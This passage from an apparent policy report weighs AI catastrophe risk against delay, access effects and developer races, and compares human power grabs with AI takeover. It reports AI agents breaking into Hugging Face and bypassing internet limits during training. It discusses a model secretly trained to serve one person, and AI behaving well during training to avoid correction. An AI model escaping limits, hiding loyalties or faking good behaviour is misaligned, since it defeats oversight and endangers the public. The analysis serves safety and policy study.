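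Bostrom has answered similar objections from readers of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He says he wouldn't defend counting only existing people as the correct view or as his all-things-considered view, but he thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out. Some people would accept a delay for the sake of their children, while others would want to hurry for their parents. On consent, he says that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but still benefits from an analysis of the risks. He concedes that people may well quote the paper misleadingly.

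These are reasonable defences of writing the paper, but much of Häggström's criticism still applies to acting on it. In Bostrom's models, an immediate launch is usually best when the risk is 1%, while Häggström expects most people to refuse. A low estimate means the imposed risk is smaller, but doesn't show that the people who bear it have agreed to it. A long delay also raises a problem of consent, since people who are dying now might want to take the chance.

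### The risk worth taking for growth

AI could also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*), Jones asks how much extinction risk would be worth taking for that wealth. As in Growiec and Prettner's model, the answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones calls γ instead of θ.

In Jones's first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about six times what an average person consumes in a year. This multiple rises as people grow richer, and they should stop using the AI when the multiple reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

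If γ is 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, the multiple rises slowly. People should use the AI for 40 years, until they consume 55 times as much as they do now, and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk has reached about 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should stop when the multiple reaches five. Americans have already passed that point, so they should never start.

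In Jones's second model, the risk occurs only once, when AI is deployed. The table shows the highest risk worth taking if AI only raises growth to 10% a year, and the highest if it also halves the death rate.

| γ | Faster growth | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In the talk slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) describes the limit as 2% or less when γ is 2 or 3. In the paper, the limit is that low only when γ is 3.

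Longer lives raise the limit so much because extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year and assumes a 1% yearly death rate, so the value of a steady stream of good years is proportional to 1/(1% + 1%), or 50. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/(1% + 0.5%), or about 67. A 25% chance of losing everything brings the expected value back down to 50, so people would accept a risk of about 25% for the longer life alone. Even infinite consumption would raise the limit only to 7.1% if γ is 2, and 2.6% if it is 3.

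Someone who puts the one-off risk at 0.5% would therefore deploy the AI in every case in the table. Growiec and Prettner's planner would refuse at θ = 2, where the limit was 0.001%, mainly because their figures imply a much higher value for a year of life.

But Jones compares deploying AI with never deploying it. He notes that waiting may be best while people can still lower the risk. A risk small enough to accept may still be worth reducing if doing so requires little sacrifice, just as a patient who would accept a 5% chance of dying in surgery still wants the surgeon to use a clean scalpel. Tom Houlden, in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended Jones's model to include pauses. A coding error at first hid some of the best solutions, but in the corrected version, a pause is worthwhile in some cases.

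### The pauses of 2026

Some AI companies have stopped parts of their work for safety reasons. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the pause lasted two weeks and covered training to prepare its latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside groups and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

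OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent had got around limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models where tools were involved. It would resume training only when it was confident that it had added enough safeguards, so the pause had no set length. Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

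Neither company appears to have published an estimate of what its pauses cost. The August pause did not delay OpenAI's main product for long, since the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI will probably lose sales from the shelved model, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of all deaths, delaying it by two weeks would lead to about 240,000 more deaths, which is as bad as adding 0.003 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. At a baseline risk of 0.5%, a pause that caused this delay would be worthwhile if it removed more than about 0.6% of that risk. The true death toll is probably lower, because a two-week pause in part of one company's training is unlikely to delay advanced AI everywhere by two weeks. The pauses may also have prevented further break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, which would be a benefit even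 if the risk of catastrophe were zero.

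## How mitigation changes who obtains advanced AI

When OpenAI paused part of its training in August 2026, its competitors were free to continue theirs. A pause like this may barely delay advanced AI but still change which company gets it first. Mitigation has an access effect when it changes which companies, states or groups obtain advanced AI.

Access effects can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe because some developers are more careful than others. Take a careful developer whose AI would carry a 1% risk and a careless one whose AI would carry a 10% risk. If the careful developer has a 60% chance of leading the field, the overall risk is

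0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%.

If a safety measure slows the careful developer so that it has only a 50% chance of leading, the overall risk rises to 5.5%. Each ten-percentage-point drop in the careful developer's chance of leading adds 0.9 points to the overall risk, a tenth of the gap between the two developers' risks, and each ten-point gain reduces it by the same amount.

Someone with a low estimate might put the two risks at 0.01% and 0.1%. The same shift then adds only 0.009 percentage points of risk, but there is still a one in ten chance that a different developer ends up in the lead. A low risk doesn't shrink any effect that a different leader has on the catastrophe-free future (ΔG in the earlier formula), so the lower the estimate, the more the access effect matters compared with the reduction in risk.

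Mitigation can change who obtains advanced AI in at least four ways. Research can make AI safe enough for more people to use, governments can limit who builds it, a company that takes precautions can fall behind its rivals, and a developer can reserve its strongest systems for chosen customers.

### Safety research and the decision to deploy

Alignment research makes AI systems more useful as well as safer. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers have used it to produce better summaries and to make models refuse harmful requests. It made OpenAI's GPT-4 more useful, so customers may pay more for it, which would give OpenAI more to spend on the next model. A useful product also attracts competitors. After OpenAI released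 ChatGPT, Google's parent company reportedly declared a "code red" and put much more effort into AI products.

Guest and colleagues worry about what they call a dangerous valley. A developer won't deploy a very unsafe system, because the developer would also suffer in a disaster. A very safe system is unlikely to cause an accident if deployed. A system between these extremes may be safe enough for the developer to profit on average but still too dangerous for society, since most of the possible victims are other people. Research that makes a very unsafe system moderately unsafe can therefore increase the danger, because a developer who had held back now deploys it.

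A simple model on the Effective Altruism Forum helps to estimate how wide the valley is. Until somebody deploys superintelligent AI, other dangers such as nuclear war have a yearly chance λ of destroying humanity. Deploying the AI would end those dangers but has a chance x of causing a catastrophe itself, and safety research lowers x at a yearly rate k. Waiting a little longer raises the chance that deployment succeeds, at a rate of kx, but exposes humanity to the other dangers, which lowers its chances at a rate of λ(1 − x). The best time to deploy is when these are equal, which happens at

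x = λ/(k + λ).

Let x be the chance that deploying advanced AI causes a catastrophe. If research removes 10% of that risk each year and other dangers have a 0.1% yearly chance of ending humanity, the world should wait to deploy until x falls to about 1%. A government that cares mainly about its own survival may deploy sooner. If it thinks it has a 1% chance each year of being wiped out in a nuclear war, it will deploy once x falls to about 9%.

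If x is 12% and somebody publishes a technique that cuts it to 8%, the government deploys at once, even though humanity would be better off if it waited. So spreading a safety technique may not lower the total risk.

Publishing the technique may still have been the better choice. Without it, the government would have waited less than three years and then deployed at a risk of 9%. Including the other dangers during the wait, the total risk would have been 9.3%, compared with 8% with the technique. Publishing does harm only if that time would have been used to make deployment safer, for instance by reaching an agreement that made every country wait until the risk was 1%. The wait would then have lasted about 25 years in all, and the total risk would have been about 3.4%. On these numbers, publishing raises the risk only if the chance of reaching such an agreement in time was more than 23%.

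This problem is less serious for people with low estimates. If deploying the AI already carries only a 0.5% risk, even the most patient decision-maker in the model would go ahead, so better safety techniques don't lead anyone to deploy who would otherwise have waited. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a similar result with a model of two states in a race. Making a technology safer can encourage states to use more powerful and more dangerous versions of it, but past a certain level of safety, every further improvement lowers the total risk. That level is lower when the states are more hostile, because hostile states need less encouragement to use the dangerous versions.

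Safety research can also shift access to advanced AI towards careful developers. In a simple example, two of three equally capable developers are careless, and each would pose a 10% risk of catastrophe if it led. The third refuses to deploy until it has a technique that reduces its risk to 1%. While it stays out, the overall risk is 10%. If research lets it compete on equal terms, it has a one-in-three chance of leading, and the overall risk falls to 7%.

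Reliable AI is also useful to people with bad aims, which Guest and colleagues call the bad principal problem. The principal is the person or organisation whose intentions the AI follows. A dictator might hesitate to run a surveillance system that could malfunction or turn on him, and alignment research would remove that worry. The research would then make an accidental catastrophe less likely but also help the dictator stay in power.

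### Licences, chips and stolen weights

A government can limit access to advanced AI by requiring a licence to train or deploy the most powerful systems, or by controlling who can buy the chips that developers need. Developers can limit access by protecting a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's permission and remove most of its safety features. By 2023, removing them took only a few hundred dollars and ordinary computers, according to research that Guest and colleagues cite.

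Limiting the number of developers leaves fewer chances for something to go wrong, including theft. A spy agency might have a 40% chance of stealing the weights from a single company. If three companies had equally powerful models and the agency had to divide its efforts, it might have a 20% chance against each, but a 49% chance of succeeding at least once.

The United States has used chips to influence who leads in AI. Stafford and colleagues describe two measures from 2022. A new law subsidised chip factories in the United States and barred the subsidised companies from building new factories in China or Russia for the most advanced chips. The government also tightened limits on chip exports to China, to stop the Chinese military from using the chips to develop new weapons. With fewer advanced chips, Chinese developers would have to train smaller models or take longer, which should lower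 their chance of leading.

The limits also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips, and its government was already investing heavily in doing so. If China succeeds, American officials will no longer be able to slow Chinese developers by withholding chips, and they may have made the two countries more hostile to each other for only a temporary advantage.

Even if the limits work, their effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on whether American developers are more careful than Chinese ones. If both would carry a 3% risk, shifting ten percentage points of the chance of leading from China to the United States doesn't change the risk. The shift then affects only who holds the technology if things go well. Two people could agree that the risk is low and on how much the limits slow China down, and still disagree about whether the limits are a good idea.

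A similar problem arises when governments try to help careful companies. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidies for safety-conscious developers don't reliably improve safety unless those developers are much more careful than their competitors. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 4% if the subsidised company leads and 5% if its rival does. A subsidy that raises the first company's chance of leading by ten percentage points, at the rival's expense, lowers the overall risk by only 0.1 points. If the subsidy also made both companies hurry, raising the risk from each by 0.2 points, it would do more harm than good.

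Licences and limits on computing power could leave a few companies or states in control of advanced AI, and Guest and colleagues mention this concentration of power as a possible disadvantage. It could also reduce safety, because with several independent developers, one is more likely to find an affordable way to make AI safe or produce convincing evidence that the usual methods are dangerous. If that developer shares what it learns, the others become safer too.

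### When a careful developer slows down

Anthropic has rewritten its safety policy partly because of the access effect. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is a voluntary set of rules for handling catastrophic risks. In early versions, the company committed to pause if its models were about to reach a new capability level before it had the required safeguards. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026.

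Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but will now adopt stronger ones only if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic argues that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

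Anthropic's old commitment was weaker than it looked, because from the second version of the policy on, a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author pushed for the 2026 change, accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

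The example from the start of the section provides a test of Anthropic's argument. The careful developer has a 60% chance of leading and a 1% risk, and its rival has a 10% risk. Suppose stronger safeguards would halve the careful developer's risk to 0.5%. If they don't slow it down, the overall risk falls from 4.6% to 4.3%. If they lower its chance of leading by just over three percentage points, the benefit disappears. Even safeguards that made its AI perfectly safe would raise the overall risk if they lowered its chance of leading by more than six points.

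These limits are the same if both risks are a hundred times smaller, because they depend only on how the two developers compare, so a low estimate does not answer Anthropic's argument. The rival's carelessness matters more. If the rival's risk is 2% instead of 10%, the careful developer can give up 20 percentage points of its chance of leading before halving its own risk stops being worthwhile. Every company has a motive to believe that its rivals are much more dangerous than it is, since this gives it a reason not to slow down.

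A careful company can also fall behind without pausing. It may turn down profitable contracts on safety grounds, which leaves it with less money to invest. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* cites Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense as an example. Reckless companies release powerful models more readily, and their financial incentives may lead them to reject even convincing safety research.

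However, rivals might follow a careful company's example. Suppose the safeguards lower the careful developer's chance of leading by ten percentage points, but its rival then adopts them and halves its own risk to 5%. The overall risk falls from 4.6% to 2.75%. If the rival ignores them, the overall risk rises to 5.25%. So the safeguards are worth adopting if there is more than about a one in four chance that the rival copies them.

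Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic had paused, people would have had good reason to believe that it took the risks seriously, which might have led to action across the industry. They also fear that other companies will use Anthropic's new policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They still came to see the policy fairly positively, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

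Letting a rival catch up can make it more careful. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a very hostile state that is only a little behind uses a risky technology because that is its only chance of winning. If it catches up, it has less need to gamble, and the risk falls. Stafford and colleagues compare such states to runners near the end of a race, who are most tempted to cheat when they are slightly too far behind to win honestly. But a moderately hostile state that is behind doesn't use the technology unless it catches up, so in that case slowing the leader raises the risk.

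### Cutting corners to win

The discussion so far has treated each developer's carelessness as fixed, but competition may also make rivals more careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

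A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins and that team's AI works. The number e measures enmity. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But the team also adds the same amount of risk in the one case in n in which it would have won anyway. It stops cutting corners when these balance, so that se/µ = 1/n, or

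s = µ/(en),

with a maximum of 1. Safety falls when there are more teams or more enmity. With µ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

Information makes the race more dangerous. The table gives the chance of disaster at the highest enmity, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Range of capability (µ) | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
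|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

When µ is 10, skill at building AI helps a team win far more than dropping every precaution does, so the risk is low if teams know only their own capabilities. Weak teams take risks but rarely win, especially against four others. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team takes fewer precautions whenever another team is close behind, which happens often when there are five. These percentages suggest how a low estimate could go wrong, though they aren't forecasts. The risk might be about 1% only because developers can't tell how close their rivals are, and it could rise severalfold if they found out.

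Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found that this result depends on how much luck affects who wins. In the older model, the team with the best score always wins. In their model, two states compete with some element of chance, and a race is decisive if a small lead makes winning very likely. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when the race is quite decisive, at least enough that a lead of 0.1 in performance gives about a 65% chance of winning. In less decisive races, public information makes the race safer, because states that learn they are far apart have less reason to compete.

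There are historical examples of both effects. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to catch up. In 1961 Americans learned that the Soviets had only four missiles, but by then the United States had 40. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals didn't start a race because they didn't know how far behind they were.

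Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which both the winner and the loser run dangerous tests. Each state then has less control over the total risk, so it has less reason to be careful. If neither state knows its own capability and enmity is 0.9, both states choose a level of safety up to 45% lower when the loser's safety matters as much as the winner's than when only the winner's matters.

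Knowing whether a rival has stopped developing AI is different from knowing how capable its AI is. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew all his competitors would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both remarks in *Racing to Ruin* and analyse the problem with a model of two companies. In the model, each company develops its technology until it decides to stop for good, and every advance by the leader raises the risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits.

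Roughly, a company in the model keeps going as long as the percentage growth in its profits exceeds the chance of disaster over the same period. If another month of work would permanently raise its profits by 2% and had a 1% chance of ending them, it would continue. When the risk is high compared with the extra profit, each company prefers to stop, but only if its rival does too. They can both stop if each sees immediately when the other does. If detection is slow enough, they may both race until disaster is certain. If they have little trust in each other's good sense, they always do. Faster detection usually helps, although at moderate levels of trust it can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first.

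When the risk is low, each company prefers to continue whether or not its rival pauses, so neither would pause voluntarily even if they trusted each other completely. The companies in the model care only about their own profits, so they may accept a risk that is worth taking for their shareholders but not for everyone else. A government that wants a pause at a low level of risk would therefore probably have to impose one.

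States might have more reason than companies to stop racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) claims that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. In the paper's model, a government can either pause completely or race at a 15% risk of catastrophe, which is three times the highest risk this report counts as low. A government that put the risk at 1% would have much less reason to stop.

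### Keeping the strongest capabilities for selected users

A developer can also control access after it has built a system. If it keeps the weights private and lets customers use the model through a website or other software, it can give different customers different capabilities. For example, if a new model is dangerously good at breaking into computers, the developer might let only a few security companies use that ability.

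Some differences in access arise before a model is released. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible, and only later trained it to refuse harmful requests. A tester who used the early version reported that it did its best to satisfy any request, however terrible. For a time, the company and its testers had a tool the public never received. Guest and colleagues note that nobody suggests OpenAI ever meant to release this version.

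In October 2024 Anthropic described plans to use its standard safeguards for most customers, with the option to adjust them for partners with different needs, such as safety testers. It would consider how trustworthy a partner was and whether the proposed use was beneficial when deciding who qualified.

Restricting a model in this way can greatly reduce the risk of misuse. Suppose 100 million people would use an unrestricted model, ten of them would try to cause a catastrophe with it, and each would have a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding. The total risk would be about 0.1%. If the developer limited the model to 10,000 of those people chosen at random, the risk would fall to about 0.00001%, and choosing them carefully should lower it further. But restricting access would not remove the risk that the AI itself gets out of control, which could happen with very few users or even during training.

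However, restrictions can also widen access. A company that would have kept a dangerous model to itself may decide it can safely release a limited version. If users find ways around the safeguards, or somebody steals the weights, more people will have the dangerous capability than if the company had released nothing. A rival might also offer a similar model to everyone.

Outsiders may not know how far a company's private models are ahead of its public ones. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic publishes a report on risks every three to six months. The report must cover models used only internally if Anthropic decides they could be significantly more dangerous than its public ones. An outside reviewer examines the report if Anthropic considers it heavily redacted and the model is "highly capable", a category that includes models that could speed up research enough to "rapidly disrupt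 the global balance of power". Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic still makes most of these judgements itself.

The selected users get a head start over everyone else. A bank will be safer if it can find the flaws in its software before criminals get the same tool, and few people would object to that. An army or intelligence agency could use the tool to attack its enemies. The advantage is brief if the developer releases the tool to everyone three months later, but if the developer never thinks a general release is safe enough, it lasts until somebody else builds or steals an equivalent.

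## How much the outcome depends on who controls advanced AI

A government that kept the only advanced AI for itself might leave everyone else with no say in their future, even if it killed nobody. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes three kinds of power that people could lose to AI systems. AI systems could control people illegitimately, people could lose the ability to build a decent life, or humanity could lose its influence over how civilisation develops. By his definitions, humanity still has that influence even if one dictator makes every decision.

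The calculations below follow him in counting as catastrophes only cases in which everyone dies or AI systems take control. A human power grab, in which a person or small group uses advanced AI to seize control of a state or the world, therefore counts as a future without catastrophe, though perhaps a very bad one.

### Surviving and flourishing

The philosopher William MacAskill argues that people who care about the distant future focus too much on whether humanity survives and too little on what happens if it does. In *Better Futures* (2025), he calls the chance of avoiding a near-worthless future this century "Surviving", and the expected value of the future if we avoid it "Flourishing". He measures that value against the best feasible future, one better than 99.99% of the ways things could go.

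In the opening essay, *Introducing Better Futures*, he supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and that the future would then be 10% as good as it could be. Guaranteeing survival would add a 20% chance of a future worth 10%, a gain of 2% of the best feasible value. Making the future as good as possible, without changing the chance of survival, would add 80% of the missing 90%, or 72%. There is 36 times as much to gain. If S is the chance of surviving and F is the value of the future if we do, the ratio is

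S(1 − F) / [(1 − S)F].

| Chance of surviving | Value if we survive | Room to improve the future, compared with room to improve survival |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 36 times |
| 95% | 5% | 361 times |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 times |
| 80% | 90% | 0.4 times |

The first three rows are MacAskill's. The last is for someone who thinks a future where everyone is healthy, free and rich would be nearly as good as possible. For that person, survival offers more room for improvement. MacAskill thinks such a future could fall far short of the best possible one. Medieval peasants dreamed of a land of plenty called Cockaigne. They would probably think people in rich countries now live there, yet those countries are far from perfect.

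He also argues that the worlds we save tend to be worse than average. Suppose half of all possible worlds are well run, with no risk of catastrophe and a future worth 100, while the other half are badly run, with a 4% risk and a future worth 50. The average risk is 2% and the average future is worth about 75. But safety work saves only badly run worlds, so removing the risk is worth 1 (2% of 50) instead of 1.5 (2% of 75).

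MacAskill considers tractability the strongest objection to his view. The ratios compare the sizes of two problems, but we may have no idea how to improve the distant future. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, he replies that AI safety also looked hopeless a decade ago, until people worked on it. A reader of the newsletter from Forethought, the research group that published the essays, asked whether that work had made anyone safer.

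Readers of the forum summary raised other doubts. MacAskill expects survival to get more attention because nearly everybody wants to live, but one reader pointed out that people spend more on their local sports team than on research into ageing, which kills most of them. Another thought survival might be bad if the future contained vast numbers of suffering animals or digital minds, whereas improving the future was good in any case. A third replied that it is hard to find work that reliably improves the future. For example, legal rights might protect digital minds from abuse, but those minds could quickly outnumber people and leave them powerless.

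MacAskill accepts that his argument fails for someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely. A low estimate of AI risk supports the argument only if the risk from other dangers is also low. He suggests working on, among other things, preventing a small group from gaining too much power. Mitigation can make this prevention easier or harder.

### When the access effect outweighs the risk reduction

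Suppose that, if there is no catastrophe, there is a 90% chance that control of advanced AI is broadly shared and a 10% chance that a narrow group has it. Let a future under broad control be worth 100 and one under narrow control be worth 60. Then the value of the future if catastrophe is avoided is

G = 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 = 96.

Let B, the value if catastrophe happens, be zero. With a baseline risk of 2%, the expected value of the future is 0.98 × 96 = 94.08.

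A government now introduces strict limits on who may build advanced AI. The limits halve the risk to 1%, but they also raise the narrow group's chance of control from 10% to 15%. That lowers G to 94 and the expected value to 0.99 × 94 = 93.06, even though catastrophe is less likely. If the government had instead halved the risk in a way that lowered the narrow group's chance to 5%, G would have risen to 98 and the expected value to 97.02.

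In the general formula, halving the risk adds r(G − B) = 0.01 × 96 = 0.96 under both policies. The access effect is (1 − p + r)ΔG = 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, which we subtract for the strict limits and add for the other policy. So the access effect is about twice as large as the benefit of halving the risk.

| Baseline risk, which mitigation halves | No mitigation | Narrow group's chance rises to 15% | Narrow group's chance falls to 5% |
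|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95.90 | 93.95 | 97.95 |
| 2% | 94.08 | 93.06 | 97.02 |
| 40% | 57.6 | 75.2 | 78.4 |

At a 40% risk, the strict limits are clearly worthwhile, because the risk reduction adds 19.2 and the access effect subtracts only 1.6. Below a baseline risk of about 4.1%, which is within the range of low estimates, the limits are no longer worthwhile, because halving the risk does not make up for a five-point rise in the narrow group's chance of control.

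A rise of about 6.2 percentage points would cancel the benefit of halving a 5% risk. The figure falls to 2.4 points for a 2% risk and 0.12 points for a 0.1% risk. Hardly anyone could predict a law's effect on the balance of power to within a tenth of a percentage point, so a person who puts the risk at 0.1% should judge strict limits mostly by their effect on who controls AI.

These results depend on the invented value of 60 for narrow control. If narrow control were worth more than about 80, the strict limits would be worthwhile even at a 2% risk. If it were worth −60, because the rulers caused more suffering than happiness, the limits would lower the expected value from 82.3 to 75.2.

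How long the narrow group stays in power matters just as much. In a future of 100 otherwise equally good centuries, a regime that made life 40% worse for one century would reduce the total by only 0.4%. The future's value would be 99.6, and the access effect would almost vanish. For somebody who counts only people now alive, the loss would still be close to 40%, because that century would cover nearly all of their remaining lives. The long-term value would be 60 only if narrow control lasted, and advanced AI gives some reason to think it could.

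### How a small group could seize power and keep it

A dictator today needs officials to collect taxes and soldiers to carry guns, and they can remove a ruler who treats them badly enough. Advanced AI could change this, as Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, explained in an April 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. If obedient AI systems did nearly all the useful work in the economy and the army, a ruler would need almost nobody's support.

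Davidson describes three routes to power:

- Somebody could take over the existing army, perhaps through a hidden weakness in its AI systems.
- A company or group could build its own weapons and economic strength until it could overthrow the government.
- An elected leader could remove the limits on their own power, as Hugo Chávez did in Venezuela after 40 years of fairly healthy democracy.

More than 200 military coups succeeded in the second half of the 20th century. Very few happened in mature democracies, but Davidson thinks AI could make those countries more vulnerable.

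The danger could begin inside an AI company. Hundreds of people currently help to develop a leading model, and some of them would probably notice if a colleague tried to use it for private ends. If AI systems did their jobs, one person could direct the work without involving anyone else. That person might train a model to appear law-abiding while secretly serving them. The model would then help to build later models and pass on its loyalty, until armies and government offices were using AI that worked for that person. Davidson also estimates that 1% of a leading company's computing power might run AI equivalent to a million capable people plotting to seize power.

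Economic growth could also turn a small lead into dominance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if growth keeps accelerating, whoever is ahead pulls further ahead even when everyone follows the same path. Suppose an economy first doubles in four years, then in two, then in one, and so on. A country one year ahead of its rival starts out 19% richer. By the time its economy has grown 32-fold, it is nearly five times as rich as the rival.

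Most of these dangers require AI that does what its owner wants. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents this as a dilemma. AI that doesn't share human goals might take over, while AI that follows human orders would give the people in charge of it more power than anybody has ever had. Plausibly, no human can be trusted with that much power. So if someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% because they expect powerful AI to be obedient, they have a reason to worry more about human power grabs. If they chose 1% because they expect AI to remain weak, they can dismiss both dangers.

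Safety work can also help prevent power grabs. In a forum discussion of AI-enabled coups, one participant said that tests for hidden goals might also reveal secret loyalties, and that security against tampering would make it harder for a rogue AI or a dishonest executive to change a model. But merging all AI development into a single national project might lower the risk from AI while making a human power grab easier.

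Another participant suggested that a human power grab could be good if it ended the race to build AI before AI took over. In the central example, guaranteed control by a narrow group, with no further risk, is worth 60, while broad control at a risk of p is worth 100(1 − p), so the power grab is better only if p is above 40%. If narrow control lost a tenth of the future's value, the threshold would be 10%, still above any low estimate. The power grab might also fail to make AI safe, since the plotters would have to trust AI systems they had taught to deceive everyone else.

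### Human power grabs and AI takeover

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, tentatively argues that rule by a human may not be better than rule by AI. Some people assume that even a selfish human ruler must be better. Davidson calls the essay a rough research note.

He starts from the claim that AI systems are, on average, likely to live up to human moral standards better than humans do. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for selfishness when they could get away with it, and people still benefit from selfishness. Developers can train AI to be kind and honest, and can watch its behaviour, and perhaps its reasoning, far more closely than anyone can watch a person.

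Several readers rejected this in comments on the version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* posted to LessWrong, a discussion forum. One argued that a sufficiently capable AI would behave perfectly during training whatever its goals, to avoid being corrected, so developers could not select for good goals by rewarding good behaviour. Another said that current models act kindly because of their instructions and can easily play crueller characters. A defender of Davidson asked what it would mean to call kindness a role if the model was kind in every situation that mattered.

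There is a little experimental evidence on whether AIs cooperate. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* quotes a study of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time and human players about 37%. In another study, communities of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate, while GPT-4o agents ended up betraying each other. The commenter notes that the models had nothing to gain or lose, so the results are weak evidence of how an AI with real power would behave.

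Davidson then considers only the AI systems and people that would actually seize power. An AI takeover would show that training had failed, which makes it more likely that the AI has bad values. But he thinks it would mainly show that developers had failed to make the AI accept human control. They might still have taught it to care about human welfare, and an AI with fairly good aims could seize power to pursue them.

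Davidson also expects the people most likely to seize control of the world to be unusually narcissistic, manipulative or callous. Some might torture their enemies out of revenge or sadism, which he thinks an AI is less likely to do. But he adds that a completely secure and extremely rich ruler would have less reason to mistreat anyone.

Davidson doubts that an AI would pursue goals that mean nothing to people, since AI systems learn many of the same concepts as we do. But understanding the idea of human happiness doesn't make an AI pursue it, and a reader replied that AI systems trained by trial and error have often learned goals their designers didn't intend.

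The disagreement over extinction is even sharper. One reader argued that hardly any competent person wants everyone dead, but an AI with unintended goals might kill everyone as a side effect. A dictator would probably keep some people alive, because most human desires, such as to be loved or feared, involve other people, and the survivors' descendants might one day be free. Another reader replied that no past ruler had been able to do without other people, but a future dictator might replace them with more entertaining and obedient AI companions.

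Finally, Davidson argues that an AI able to take over would be highly competent, and so less likely than a human to make a disastrous mistake. He concedes that a human ruler who followed AI advice could do equally well. He also gives a serious reason to doubt his optimism, which is that future AI systems may spend most of their training on automated tasks that reward results, with training for kindness added only at the end. OpenAI's agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 fit this worry better than they fit his picture of kind and honest chatbots.

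Davidson leans towards the view that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover. One reader said the same arguments left them thinking human rule would be better in expectation. Much of the dispute depends on how hard it is to give AI good values. An AI that took over might be fairly benevolent if this is easy, but would probably kill everyone or leave a future with little of value if it is hard. People who put a low chance on AI catastrophe often think it is easy, so they have more reason than most to take Davidson's conclusion seriously.

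### How much is lost if AI takes control

Setting B to zero treats an AI takeover as the loss of everything. In a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant guessed that AI systems that seized power would achieve 10% to 30% of the value of a future under human control. Another estimated that AI that doesn't share our goals would have 15% of the value of AI that does, if people built either one tomorrow. The first participant said the question was important but had received little study.

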